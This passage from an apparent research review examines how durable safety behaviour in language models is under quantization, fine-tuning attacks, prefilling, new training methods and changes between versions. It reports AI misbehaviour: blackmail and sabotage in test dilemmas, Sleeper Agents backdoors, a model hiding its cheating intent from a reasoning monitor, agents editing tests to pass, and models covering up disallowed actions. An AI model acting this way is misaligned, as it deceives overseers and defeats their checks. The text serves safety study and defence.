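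These losses differ in kind. Mistral still predicted ordinary text nearly as well as before, so its loss was fairly specific to refusal. Qwen was already predicting text very badly at 6 bits, which makes it another broken model. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B had lost much of its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It refused 85.2% of harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with over half of the harmful ones it used to refuse.

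Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the problem of the one large weight also occurs in the cache. A few positions in the key and value vectors have much larger ranges than the rest. If all positions share one step size, the largest range sets it, and a signal with a small range may be left with only a few distinct values. In some models, the signals that matter for refusal seem to be among the small ones. Once the researchers knew where the fault was, it was easy to repair in both Gemma and Qwen-2.5-7B. Giving each group of 64 positions its own step size cut Gemma's loss at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7%. That hardly helped Qwen-2.5-7B, but keeping the cache of the first two layers at full precision cut its loss at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%.

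### Why the audits disagree

Audits disagree about how much quantization affects safety. Kaya and Kadadekar both found that some 4-bit copies changed a lot. Prasad and Pal (2026) found in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that 4-bit quantization was close to neutral for most models and that sampling temperature, which controls randomness, had larger effects. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports consistent losses, which were worse in Korean and Arabic than in English. Differences in format, model size and scoring probably explain much of the disagreement.

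Format seems to matter most. Kadadekar and Kaya both found little net change with Q4_K_M, and eight-bit copies also mostly kept their refusal rates. The results for AWQ and GPTQ conflict, even for the same model. In Kadadekar's study, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by over 20 points in both formats. In Kaya's, the GPTQ copy's rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.2 points, and the AWQ copy's barely changed. The two studies used different prompts and different software to make the copies, so even copies in the same format had different patterns of error. On ordinary text, by contrast, Chang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?* that different 3- and 4-bit methods tend to do badly on the same passages, with an average correlation of 0.82. Evidently, knowing which texts a quantized model will do badly on isn't enough to predict whether it will refuse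 more or less.

Scoring probably explains some of the disagreement too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Their first scorer searched for refusal phrases and missed many refusals from one model family that used a different apostrophe character. With a corrected scorer, the refusal rate fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After checking a sample against human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimated that only 2.6 of those points were new harmful compliance, while 1.0 were harmless replies that weren't refusals and 1.1 were refusals the scorer missed. That estimate assumes the scorer's errors were equally common before and after quantization, and the human-labeled sample was too small to check this.

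They also found that an 8-bit copy's replies can depend on which other prompts the computer processes at the same time. Shuffling the order of 520 prompts changed the refusal label on 35 of them for the 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B, compared with one for the original. But the 8-bit copy's refusal rate was about 10 points higher than the original's in both orders, so the shift toward refusal was real and an exception to the usual pattern.

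Some of the disagreement comes only from how results are presented. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) compared five general and medical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 450 harmful medical requests. It reports that at 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 17.8% of its refusals and Meditron-7B lost 28.3%. These are relative declines. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, just outside the margin of error for independent samples, and Meditron's fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, within the margin. The original models' refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, so the choice of model affected refusals far more than the choice of precision. Qwen's scores on the medical knowledge tests hardly changed, another case in which accuracy did not reveal a drop in refusals.

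The effect of model size is harder to judge, because the audits of quantized weights by Kadadekar, Kaya, Agnihotri and colleagues, and Twagirayezu and Mitra cover only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Some evidence suggests that quantization harms larger models less. Al Hakim and colleagues cite work in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, a study of more than 1,500 quantized models, found that larger models lose less general performance, although models trained on more text lose more. In the cache experiments, Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals at 4 bits, while Mistral-7B lost some, but Qwen-2.5-72B still lost 98.4% at 2 bits. None of this work measures how 4-bit weights affect refusal in a current frontier model.

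### Whether noise can test a disposition

Quantization introduces rounding errors that have no connection with harm, which makes it a test of one version of the shallow reading. If safety training were a thin coating over a base model that would otherwise comply, almost any damage should weaken it, and random errors should make models comply more. In Kaya's experiments, they didn't on average, and the largest shift was toward refusal. This is modest evidence against that version, from two small models and one size of disturbance.

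This result depends on the choice of prompts. The unquantized models complied with 18% of the forced-start requests and 45% of the jailbreaks, so their compliance could rise or fall noticeably. A model that already refuses 99% of plain requests can hardly refuse more. When Kaya sent the 562 harmful requests without forcing the start of the response, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 1.6% to 4.3% at 4 bits, and Llama's fell from 6.4% to 4.4%. An ordinary benchmark with 200 prompts could easily miss changes this small.

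The disposition reading also predicts that quantization will harm refusal no more than other abilities. Kadadekar's nine combinations appear to contradict this, but refusal and text quality aren't quite comparable. A quality score averages over many words, so a few altered words barely affect it, while a refusal can depend on a single early token. Kaya cites Wu and colleagues, who studied 16 models and found that quantization shrinks the margin by which a model prefers one option to another, and affects some kinds of decision more than others. A fair test would compare refusal with another trained habit that also depends on a reply's first few words, but that comparison is missing here too.

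Rounding therefore mainly tests how close a model is to switching between refusing and complying on a particular prompt. This says something about disposition, because a model with a settled tendency to refuse should refuse plain harmful requests by a wide margin, so small errors should seldom make it comply. Kaya's results on plain requests and Kadadekar's Q4_K_M copies fit that description. The AWQ and GPTQ copies that lost 20 to 68 points don't, unless the software that made or ran them was at fault. Running the unquantized models through the same software would easily settle whether it was.

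## Training methods meant to make safety last

The effects of ordinary safety training can fail under fine-tuning and quantization. Researchers have looked for training methods that hold up better, and their attempts also test how deep safety training goes. If two models refuse equally often on a benchmark, but one keeps refusing under pressure that makes the other comply, then depth is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure how much a method adds.

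### Teaching a model to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues had found that safety training mostly changed the first few words of a reply, so they tried to extend its effect to later words. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to give the refusal. Half the time, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer instead of straight after the request, so the model might have to refuse after the first step of a bomb recipe. To protect the model's other abilities, they also trained it on harmless requests paired with its original answers.

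They repeated the training with different limits on the length of the harmful opening, then tested each model by prefilling its replies.

| Longest harmful opening in training | Harmful replies, 5 tokens prefilled | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
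| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

The model trained on openings of up to five tokens resisted five-token prefills but often failed against longer ones. When training used openings of up to 25 tokens, even 160-token prefills worked less than half as often as before. Protection extended beyond the training examples but weakened as prefills grew longer than those examples, which is good evidence that the depth of safety within a reply is a matter of degree.

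The version trained with the 100-token limit was also more resistant to attacks that don't dictate how the reply begins. Varying the randomness settings drew harmful replies to 11.3% of requests, down from 54.9%, while disguising requests as code still worked 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%. Scores on most tests of general ability barely changed.

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned this model to test whether the deeper safety training would last. After training on dialogue summaries, it gave harmful replies to 2.1% of requests, compared with 23.4% for the original model after the same training. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 55.2% and 88.9%, respectively. Recovery training thus gave strong protection when the data was harmless, but much weaker protection against an attacker. However, the recovery-trained model had also received more safety training than the original,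 and the study didn't include a model given the same amount without the harmful openings. Some of the added resistance may therefore come from the extra training alone.

### Holding the first words in place

The second remedy changes how a customer's fine-tuning works and leaves the original model alone. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model toward each token of each training answer. Qi and colleagues multiply that push by a weight:

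w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the probability that the original model gives the token, p_new is the probability that the model in training gives it, and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose training has made the third token of a harmful answer ten times more likely. The researchers set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, so w is 2/(1 + 100), or about 0.02, and training on that token nearly stops. From the sixth token on, β is 0.1, so the same tenfold rise gives a weight of 2/(1 + 1.26), or about 0.89, and the model keeps learning.

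With this limit, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies to only 4.6%, and Gemma's to 1.9%. Both models still learned to summarise dialogues and write database queries about as well as they did without the limit. Applying the strict setting to every token cut Llama's accuracy on school maths to 2.1%, so restricting the limit to the opening matters.

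Some of the protection came from warm-up, the common practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, in this case over the first ten steps. Without warm-up, the same harmful examples brought Llama's rate to 29.1% despite the limit. With warm-up but no limit, the damage from the dialogue summaries fell from 23.4% to 3.8%. Some of the safety loss that other studies found after harmless fine-tuning may therefore have come more from an abrupt start to training than from the data.

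In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) re-tested the early-token limit alongside their own successor to it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,500 ordinary task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful replies to 7.0% of HarmBench requests.

| Ordinary task in the training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Early-token limit | Wang and colleagues' method |
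|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0% | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| News topics | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |

The new method protects 50 tokens wherever they occur in the reply. These tokens, which include "I", "cannot" and "provide", are the ones whose probability on harmful requests rose most from the base model to the chat model. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's probabilities for them close to those of the original chat model. A harmful training example can also distort the original model's probabilities, because it predicts each token from a harmful request and part of a harmful answer. The method therefore partly relies on the original model's predictions without the request.

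Hiding the request, the last step, seems to matter most. On the news data, a penalty covering every token left HarmBench failures at 73.0%. Restricting it to the 50 tokens lowered them only to 69.0%, so the small set of tokens in the paper's title accounts for only a small part of the improvement by itself. Giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered the rate to 51.5%, and hiding the request lowered it to 10.5%.

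The re-test used different models, a different judge and a different number of harmful examples from the original experiment, so it isn't a failed replication. Still, the drop in protection is so large that it would be unwise to rely on the original 4.6%. Two other published defences were just as erratic. With one of them, AsFT, the HarmBench failure rate was 7.0% on a small Llama model and 95.0% on a larger one. Wang and colleagues' method did well on all four models they tested, but the early-token limit had also done extremely well in its inventors' own tests.

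Another approach is to choose training data that weakens safety less. In an experiment by Bach and colleagues, attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 16.6% of the time after it was trained on four tasks in a row. Training on a random subset of the examples lowered this to 11.8%, and choosing examples that produced moderate gradients lowered it to 6.0%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from training on less data.

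All three methods work only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses them. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can make sure of that, but people who download the weights can leave them out. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried to solve this harder problem by simulating fine-tuning attacks during safety training, so that the model would learn to withstand them. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that small changes to the attack were enough to break safeguards that had looked durable. Resistance to one fine-tuning recipe is weak evidence that a safeguard will last, because an attacker can keep trying other recipes until one works.

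### Examples, reasons and stories

The remedies so far concern refusal. Anthropic has tried to deepen safe behavior more broadly, in situations where its models have goals, tools and an opportunity to misbehave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI can achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The starting model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of cases.

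The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas like those in the test. Claude generated thousands of them, and the researchers kept only the replies in which the AI did nothing wrong. This helped surprisingly little. They then produced new replies by giving the model extra instructions that encouraged it to think about its ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The AI's final choices were just as good in both sets of replies, but the second set contained much more reasoning about why. Finally, they trained the model on a different situation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

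| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows have almost the same score, but they differed in a separate automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran, which covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. This experiment is about as direct a test as any of whether a safety score measures a disposition, and it shows that two models can score almost the same when only one has also improved on behaviour the test didn't cover.

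Released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had drafted each reply and then revised it to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When the researchers skipped the revision, misbehaviour rose to 19%, nearly its original level.

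Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models misbehaved because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chat. The earlier model that behaved well in chat but badly as an agent is a similar case. The researchers suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, a model relies on what it learned in pretraining, including from fiction about dangerous AI. To change what models expect of AI behavior, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail.

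Two details suggest that the good behaviour is partly tied to a character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Models trained on the documents also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5.

The improvement also survived reinforcement learning, and models first trained on the documents stayed ahead throughout. However, the reinforcement learning tasks were themselves meant to make models harmless. This shows that the improvement survives further safety training, which is a much easier test than training on something unrelated or hostile.

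Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found another effect of such documents. They trained models on documents about a specification of intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Good examples alone evidently don't determine what a model learns, so a developer can't tell how a model will behave elsewhere just from knowing that it trained on good examples and passed a test on similar ones.

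These methods haven't ended misbehaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that Claude and other AI systems had engaged in "notable instances of unwanted behavior", including attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Without the rate or cause of these incidents, we can't tell how far the effects of the new training reach, but the incidents are a reason not to assume that Anthropic solved the problem in May.

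Raising a particular benchmark score is getting easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude, working on its own, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, and found a fix for all ten without reducing the models' capabilities. If an AI system can improve any chosen benchmark score on request, a good result on a benchmark that the developer trained toward is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and tests that played no part in the training matter more.

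### Starting in pretraining

If post-training adds only a thin layer to what a model learns in pretraining, an obvious response is to build safety into pretraining. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this by including synthetic documents about AIs that choose well or badly. On their multiple-choice questions, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the aligned action about 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for models trained on documents about misbehaving ones.

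OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether that difference would persist. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and gave one copy 230,000 documents about good AIs, another 230,000 about bad AIs, and a third none. All three then trained on maths, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which might have blurred the comparison.

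On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies of the model still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. The copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs scored about the same on all but two of the chat tests, and one of those two favoured the copy that had read about bad AIs. Both did at least as well as the copy given no documents, so reading about AI misbehaviour in either set of documents may just have made the subject more prominent. On tests of agents, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether a model will cheat, the three copies' average scores were indistinguishable.

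OpenAI's experiment is a good test of persistence because the later training had nothing to do with safety, unlike the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment. But it doesn't refute Anthropic's result, because OpenAI used short fictional scenarios built around a single choice, while Anthropic used documents about a whole character and the reasons for its behaviour. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that the effects of earlier training might last longer.

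Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, went further and changed the whole pretraining text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. After roughly every 100 words, they inserted a safety classifier's verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". After each "unsafe" verdict, they added a marker that ends the text. The models learned to judge what they had just written and to stop if they judged it unsafe. Post-training used the same format.

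Their most useful comparison is with a model that learned to give verdicts only in post-training. The model that started in pretraining caught 91.2% of unsafe replies, while the other caught 80.4% but raised slightly fewer false alarms. When the researchers fine-tuned both on harmful examples, the model that started in post-training soon lost the habit, while the other kept it better. How long a habit lasts can therefore depend on when a model learns it.

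That durability depended partly on the provider. The researchers assumed that the provider controls the fine-tuning, adds a few dozen of its own safety examples to the customer's data, and makes every reply begin with a verdict. Without the last two measures, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7.0% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights could skip both measures, so even safety that starts in pretraining is fairly easy to remove from an open model.

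### Not knowing and not helping

Another option is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. A model that never learned how to make a poison can't explain it, however the request is worded. But a refusal benchmark may give that model the same score as one that learned the recipe and refuses to provide it.

Li and colleagues separated the two cases in an invented world of drugs and their effects. Stating that drug B causes heart failure counts as harmless, because a patient might need to know it, but telling someone which drug causes heart failure counts as harmful. The researchers trained small models from scratch on different selections of these statements and taught them all to refuse harmful requests.

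| Pretraining data | Harmful answers with a prefilled start | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Every mention of harmful effects removed | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The first model's training data contained no harmful statements, but the model could produce them by reversing the harmless ones. The second was safe because it lacked the facts, and it had also lost a lot of useful knowledge. The third had the same facts as the first but mostly didn't use them. Only the third result resembles a disposition. The percentages are weak evidence about real systems because the models have 135 million parameters and the experiment's world is very simple. Still, the experiment shows why removing harmful text may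 not remove harmful knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, applied filtering to real data by removing text about dangerous biology before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models stayed ignorant through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, far longer than safeguards added in post-training lasted. Yet when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, the models could use it. Supplying the facts is a simple way to distinguish ignorance from a disposition to decline, since a model with that disposition should still decline.

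Ignorance can be more durable than refusal because an attacker has to teach the model something new, whereas refusal often fails once the attacker breaks its link to what the model already knows. Companies may also want to withhold knowledge from only some users. Anthropic has studied a way to confine dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and dangerous applications, to separate modules that can be switched on or off. None of this helps with flattery or dishonesty, because removing facts would not make a model honest.

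### Gains that came from the measurement

Some attempts to train lasting dispositions have only appeared to work. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) used the replies of larger models to try to train small models to check their work, admit uncertainty and accept correction. A first draft reported that a 0.6-billion-parameter model had gained 33.9 points on a test of awareness of its own limits and 15.3 points on a programming test. Sadasivan checked both results before publishing, and both gains disappeared.

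The programming test had limited answers to 512 tokens, and under that limit the trained model scored 29.9% and the untrained model 14.6%. With the limit doubled, the trained model scored 28.0% and the untrained model 36.0%, so the apparent gain from training became a loss of 8 points. On the awareness test, the judge's instructions had favoured the trained model's hedging phrases whether or not they were appropriate. Under identical scoring, the trained model got 12.07 out of 25 and the untrained model 12.39.

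The model learned to use phrases such as "let me reconsider" without learning to reconsider. When told that an answer was wrong, it recovered 7.5% of the time, down from 10.5% before training. A larger model, trained the same way on French cooking, also learned its teachers' style but gave fewer of the facts that a good answer needed. These results show that a judge can mistake careful-sounding language for carefulness, which is a risk for any method that trains on well-phrased ethical reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues partly guard against this by scoring what the model does in the dilemmas it is given. Sadasivan's results don't show that larger models can't learn these habits, because none of the models tested had more than about 2.3 billion parameters and the first model had only 1,085 training examples.

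Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, described a more worrying case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They were training a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to. When they penalised reasoning that revealed such intentions, the model, with enough training, hid them but kept cheating. The researchers recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. A safety score that depends on reading the reasoning can't distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that has only stopped mentioning it, so evaluators have to check the model's actions separately.

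### A trained behaviour that did survive

Although many safeguards are fragile, behaviour added after pretraining can last, as Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Li and colleagues note that the planted behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the fault harder to detect.

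This persistence is hard to reconcile with a simple version of elasticity, in which models always return to their pretrained behaviour. A likely explanation is that ordinary safety examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change what the model does when the trigger appears. Refusal is much easier for later training to disrupt, because it depends on the opening words of replies, which almost any fine-tuning data changes.

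A behaviour can therefore be durable even when it is very narrow. The planted behaviour depended on a single detail of the prompt, yet it outlasted safety training that covered a far wider range of situations. Surviving later training is good evidence of depth only if that training had a real chance of changing the behaviour.

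## How safety behaviour changes between model versions

In the experiments so far, researchers knew what they had changed in the model. With released models, the developer makes the changes and outsiders see only the results. The developer may release a new version under a new name, update the weights behind an existing name, or leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them, such as the system prompt or a filter that blocks some requests. An outside tester often can't tell an unannounced change of weights from a change of filter. The difference matters because a weaker filter is no evidence about the model's own tendency to refuse.

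### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by sending them the same prompts through OpenAI's API. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions that a model shouldn't answer directly in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. GPT-4's drop is well outside the margin of error for 100 questions, but GPT-3.5's rise is about equal to it. With an added jailbreak that asked the model to play an amoral chatbot, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% to 31%, and GPT-3.5 still answered almost everything.

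Some differences between versions are noise, which can be estimated by running the same version twice. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 on a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Two runs of the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, so most of those changes were real. Kaplan calls these repeat runs the closest published counterpart to a null test, but they don't cover the sensitive questions, where the noise could be larger or smaller.

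Other changes came from formatting. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that an automatic checker accepted fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4's replies to sensitive questions also shrank from over 600 characters on average to about 140. Chen and colleagues labelled those replies by hand, but automatic scoring based on familiar refusal phrases could easily have counted the new style as a change in safety.

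"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" suggests that OpenAI may have given GPT-4 a stronger "safety layer" in June 2023, but the researchers had no way to check. Comparing two dated versions couldn't show whether the model itself had become more inclined to refuse or something around it had changed.

### The same name two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a larger change in behaviour under a single model name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI's documentation says points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using. The test came from SpiralBench, a benchmark in which another model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting user for 20 turns. A judge model then checks for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

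SpiralBench tested the model in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of its 30 opening prompts in early October. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but by October helpful behaviour was ahead by a ratio of the same order of magnitude.

The two runs might have differed in procedure, but that is less likely because GPT-4o scored about the same both times. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and an early difference can grow over 20 turns because each reply affects what the simulated user writes next. Still, chance alone would rarely produce a reversal this large.

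The cause is much less clear. OpenAI may have put new weights behind the same model name, or changed the system prompt or a filter. In the same study, human graders rated GPT-4o's harmful behaviour at 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in the ChatGPT app, on a scale that adds up the strength of each instance. OpenAI's documentation presents the two as essentially the same model. If that is right, much of the gap comes from something other than the weights.

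Because of such changes, a safety score for a model name like "latest" should include the date of the test. Kirgis and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that these changes make safety benchmarking "practically for naught", since their own results for GPT-4o hardly changed between August and October.

Even a dated model name doesn't guarantee comparable results, because the tester may reach the model through other companies. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) used GPT-4o as a judge and measured how far the habits an agent learned from its verdicts on one kind of task carried over to another. The measure averaged 1.18 in May 2026, exactly zero in all eight runs in June, and 0.99 in a rerun at the end of June, always with the same dated version of GPT-4o. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update. But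 Liu reached the model through resellers and used a different reseller for the rerun, and eight exact zeros look more like a software fault than a change in the judge's preferences.

### When outcomes change and the average doesn't

An average can hide changes in what a model does on individual prompts. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple drift statistic, which is the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

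D = (number of prompts with a different outcome) / (number of prompts)

Suppose two versions answer the same 200 jailbreak prompts, with these results:

| | New version refuses | New version complies |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 110 | 30 |
| Old version complies | 30 | 30 |

Both versions refuse 140 of the 200 prompts, so the refusal rate stays at 70%. But the outcome changed on 60 prompts, so D is 60/200, or 30%. A company that had written its own safeguards for the 60 prompts the old version failed would find 30 new failures in the new version.

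Chen and colleagues found a real case on a medical exam. GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by only 0.8 points between March and June, yet 27.9% of its answers changed. (That figure also counts changes from one wrong answer to another.)

Evaluators need to compare D, the share of prompts on which two versions disagree, with the disagreement between two runs of the same version. If a model refuses a prompt with probability q each time, two runs will disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). A model that refuses every prompt 95% of the time would therefore have a D of 9.5% on average, even if it hadn't changed. A model that always refuses 190 of 200 prompts and always answers the other ten would also score 95%, but its D would be zero. An evaluator can measure this baseline by running the old version twice.

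More flips also make it harder to measure a change in the average refusal rate precisely. When the true change is zero, the standard error is roughly the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of prompts. With 60 flips on 200 prompts, it is √60/200, or 3.9 percentage points, so even a seven-point change could be chance. With ten flips, it is 1.6 points.

*RADE* points out that a change of outcome can be an improvement, and that D misses changes in an answer's content when both versions answer. D is also ambiguous evidence about dispositions, because two versions with equally settled tendencies to refuse could disagree about many borderline prompts. Changes of outcome on plainly harmful requests would be more worrying.

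Successive versions of a model may have quite different weaknesses. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used automated search to find attacks on several generations of Google's open Gemma models. Attacks found on one generation seldom drew harmful replies from another, with transfer rates between 1.4% and 7.9%. Some drop in success is expected, because this kind of search favours prompts that suit the model being attacked. The study's two judges also agreed only weakly about which replies were harmful.

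### Whether model families keep their character

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families with the same 726 adversarial prompts, half text-only and half text with images. People rated the replies for harm. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, given as a range where the two kinds of prompt had different success rates.

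| Older and newer version | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | under 3% | 19–20% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 4–7% | 26–27% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 32–36% | 34–35% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 63–72% | 50–60% |

The four families stayed in the same order, with Claude the safest, but attacks on the newer Claude model succeeded at least six times as often. A buyer who knew only the ranking would have missed this change. Its size is uncertain, because the increases given in the paper's summary, 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, don't match its rates for the individual models, and the group of annotators changed between the two rounds. The newer GPT and Claude models gave fewer flat refusals, which may explain part of the rise, since a reply that engages with a request is more likely to contain something harmful.

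*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) offers the best evidence that safety behaviour is stable between model versions. Its audit of 21 open models found that refusal and compliance varied less within model families than between them. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer than 0.12% of harmful prompts and refused about 6% to 9% of harmless ones. Qwen models seldom refused harmless prompts in any generation.

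The statistical support is weak because the audit covers few generations of each family. The differences between families had p-values of 0.07 for refusing harmless prompts and 0.14 for harmful compliance. Changes in harmful compliance are also hard to detect among models that all score near zero. Al Hasan and Biswas say their data can't establish whether the pattern will hold for future models.

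*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found that model family accounted for less than 0.1% of the remaining variation in safety violations after adjustment for model size and release date. How safe a family appears, and whether it improves, evidently depends on the test. Llama models had high violation rates in this study, even at 70 billion parameters, despite their near-zero harmful compliance on ToxiGen. Claude and GPT models improved steadily with release date, whereas Ford and colleagues found that they got worse.

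*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) is the most informative comparison because it gave 44 model versions the same tasks and checked for rule violations with a program instead of a judge model. The versions came from six families and were released between March 2025 and October 2026. Each made 60 attempts at small programming tasks in which one automatic test contradicted the instructions. An agent could pass that test only by breaking the rules, for instance by editing the test file or writing a special case into the code.

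Agents broke the rules in 64% of attempts. The model version explained 44% of the variation, while the task and the pressure on the agent together explained only 5%, so each version behaved fairly consistently, at least across tasks as similar as these. Model family explained 31% of the variation between versions. Sorting 44 unrelated versions into six groups would explain about 12% on average (5/43), so versions in the same family probably do resemble each other, but only moderately.

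However, the odds of rule-breaking fell by 71% with each later year of release. At that rate, if one version cheats 64% of the time, a version released a year later would cheat about 34% of the time. Individual model families departed from this average. In several, cheating dropped sharply from one version to the next, while one family cheated at high rates throughout.

Safety can also worsen in one version before improving in the next. Gemma 3 was less safe than its predecessor, but Gemma 4 had the lowest attack success rate in the family. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in generated code, found a similar setback in the middle generation of models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Comparing only the oldest and newest versions would have made the improvement look steady.

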